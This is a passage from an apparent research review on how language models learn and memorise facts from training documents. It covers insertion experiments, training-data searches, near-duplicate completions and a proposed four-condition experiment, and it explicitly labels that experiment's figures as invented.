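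The answer options explain part of the gain. For example, a question about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon" had the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of all questions, and the model often chose it before training. Of the questions about the trained events that the model got right only after training, it had previously answered about a quarter with this option.

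Even when a document's facts are invented, the trained model's score on similar invented documents that it did not train on is a better baseline than its score before training on the document, which is not enough on its own.

The results for wording were much clearer. With repeated training, the models learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of documents they had trained on, but they almost never did so for held-out documents. The models memorised structured outlines of each event's facts fastest, but training on these outlines improved their answers less than training on varied documents did. The set of outlines was smaller, so the models repeated it more often, which may account for some of the difference.

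### Exact copies and rewordings

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts during pretraining. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus inserted texts, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. The texts with zero insertions serve as controls within the same model, which solves the baseline problem in *FictionalQA*.

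Recall of the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. Each biography lists facts such as a person's birthplace, university, email address and a random identification code. When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing fact almost perfectly after 16 insertions. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model was much less accurate and couldn't produce the identification code, though it could do so when continuing the biography. Even models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name, because Wei and colleagues had chosen names to suit the nationalities.

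Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that were reworded each time they were inserted. When the prompt gave everything except one fact, the larger model trained on rewordings chose the right option 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only the name and the biography had appeared many times, the model trained on rewordings did better. Training on exact copies therefore seems to help a model complete a familiar text, but rewordings seem to help it more when it has to answer without that text.

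*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that repeatedly training Qwen3-4B on one statement could teach it to recite a new fact but not necessarily to use it. Training eight times longer did not help, but more varied examples narrowed the gap between reciting the fact and using it.

Researchers usually ask a model about a paper by its title, which is more like giving it only a person's name than the rest of the biography. Fifty secondary sources might therefore teach a model to answer such questions better than fifty copies of the paper would. The analogy is imperfect because every reworded biography contained all the facts, while a citing paper or tutorial leaves out most of a paper's details.

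Training on reworded text doesn't always raise scores on the original. Models trained on reworded exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions, but they may have been too weak for the exam. The larger model trained without insertions scored only 28%, and random guessing would score 25%.

Wei and colleagues also showed that a model can train on a text and retain little or no measurable trace of it. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. The same number of insertions also had less effect in the larger collection. For texts inserted once among 500 billion tokens, the best detection method could tell an inserted text from a control only 55 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

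### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their training data, so a researcher can search it for the answer to each question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. They used 14,180 questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and SQuAD. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to 100 pages, a program looked for the answer in them, and a language model checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. This last check is needed because answers often appear by coincidence. For example, for a question about which team won a women's basketball championship, the search found "South Carolina" on a page about another team's loss.

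Between 66 and 71% of the questions had an answer in the training data. A model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of these questions in Natural Questions and 11.4% in SQuAD. For questions with no answer in the training data, the figures were 0.8% and 1.5%, so open-ended factual questions are evidently hard to answer by guessing.

Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared on more than 50 pages as on those whose answers appeared on one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, didn't show this difference, but they answered almost no questions correctly.

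This is an observational comparison, because Gu and colleagues did not choose which answers the training data contained. Questions whose answers were missing from the data may be harder. Even when given the SQuAD passage containing the answer, the 1.9-billion-parameter model did better on questions whose answers were in its training data (67% compared with 55%). Gu and colleagues take this to mean that what a model has learned complements what it reads, but a difference in difficulty could produce the same gap.

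Finding an answer in the training data also doesn't show which document the model learned it from, because counting the pages that contain the answer doesn't measure how much each one contributed. Some of the pages may have had no lasting effect, like the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted early in training. Gu and colleagues note that tracing where a model learned a fact remains an open problem.

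If a search finds the answer only in the paper, that is stronger evidence that the model remembers the paper, but the search can miss other sources. For example, a search for the 44-layer network's 7.17% error would miss a page that reports its accuracy as 92.83%. A thorough search is still useful for finding details that few other texts repeat, or papers that the model probably knows only from secondary sources.

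### Texts that models complete after their removal

A search finds only what the researcher looks for, so it may miss a very similar text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on web pages, then collected 50-token passages that the model could complete exactly when given the first half. There were about 150,000 such passages for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

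When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of the passages, the new models could still complete up to 40% of them. The strictest rule deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the models could then complete about 1% of the passages. This rule removed 31% of the training text, so part of the drop may come from training on less data.

Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data for every surviving passage they investigated. One passage came from a website that has the question "Where did the Irish McSweeney family come from?" and uses the same wording on its pages about other surnames. Under the stricter rules, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

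The 40% figure applies only to passages that a model had already memorised, many of them standard text that appears on thousands of pages, so it does not mean that a model could complete 40% of the sentences in a deleted paper. But a well-known paper also has near-duplicates. A model that reproduces its abstract almost certainly trained on some form of that abstract, though not necessarily on the paper itself. A developer could also truthfully say that the paper was absent from the training data even if a slightly different version was present.

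Even the strictest rule is too weak for questions about facts, because a tutorial that explains residual networks in different words may not share five consecutive tokens with the ResNet paper. Researchers would have to remove texts by meaning, which is much harder. *Rewriting History* (2025) tried this by removing documents that mention the relevant terms together or that a search engine ranks as relevant to a fact. Removing these documents made models less likely to learn the fact but didn't always prevent it, and adding them didn't guarantee that models would learn it.

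### An experiment with four conditions

The most direct way to find out which questions measure paper-specific knowledge is to control the paper and its secondary sources separately. A researcher could write a few thousand invented papers, along with citing passages, tutorials and code documentation for each. The model would train on the paper only, its secondary sources only, both, or neither, with each paper assigned to a condition at random. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

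| Question | Neither | Paper only | Secondary sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 20% | 60% | 85% | 87% |
| Authors | 1% | 25% | 60% | 65% |
| Headline result | 1% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Obscure result | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

In this example, training on the paper raises accuracy on questions about the method from 20% to 60% when the paper is the only source. When the model also trains on secondary sources, the paper raises accuracy only from 85% to 87%, so a correct answer is just 0.87 / 0.85 = 1.02 times as likely if the model trained on the paper. For the obscure result, a correct answer is ten times as likely if the model trained on the paper, with or without secondary sources.

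The researcher would have to decide how many copies of each text to include. Equal numbers of mentions in the paper and in secondary sources would show which kind of text a model learns more from. A realistic mixture, with far more secondary sources, would show what to expect for a famous paper. The secondary sources should also leave out most of the paper's details, as real ones do.

One training run could cover all four conditions, because different papers can be assigned to different conditions. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten unrelated experiments at once while training models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They changed 1.8% of the training data, reproduced the main results of five earlier studies, and found negligible interference between the experiments. In one experiment, a program regularly tested the model on some invented facts and adjusted how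 often those facts appeared in the training data. A similar program could help prevent the model from failing nearly every question in every condition.

The number of papers required is a greater difficulty. With one question per paper and accuracy near 50%, the comparison needs about 1,600 papers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Asking more questions per paper would reduce this number, but not proportionally, because answers about the same paper are correlated.

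No study seems to have run this experiment on scientific papers. *Hubble* comes close to covering three of the four conditions for its biographies. It has models trained on exact copies, on rewordings and on neither, but none trained on both. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a purer version of the condition with only secondary sources. It spread facts about each invented subject over 200 to 300 short texts in each language, such as forum replies and advertisements, none of them based on an original document.

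### From small models to large ones

Results from small models may not hold for frontier models, and some differ by model size even within a single study. The 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on reworded biographies could sometimes pick the facts from a list but could not state them in its own output. The larger model did learn to recall facts from rewordings. Likewise, the smallest nanochat models showed no effect of how often an answer appeared.

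Larger models memorise a text after fewer repetitions, but they usually train on more data, which weakens the effect of each text. Wei and colleagues used at most 500 billion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether invented documents would have any visible effect if they made up 0.0005% of the training data instead of 5%. A single paper's share of a frontier model's training data is far smaller than 0.0005%.

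A larger model's better inference is likely to change the results too. In the four-way experiment, a frontier model trained on neither the paper nor its secondary sources might describe 50% of the methods correctly, compared with 20% for a small model. Training on the paper would then appear to add less, because the model could work out more without it. Questions about arbitrary details should be less affected, so conclusions about them are the most likely to carry over from small models, provided the larger model retains the details at all.
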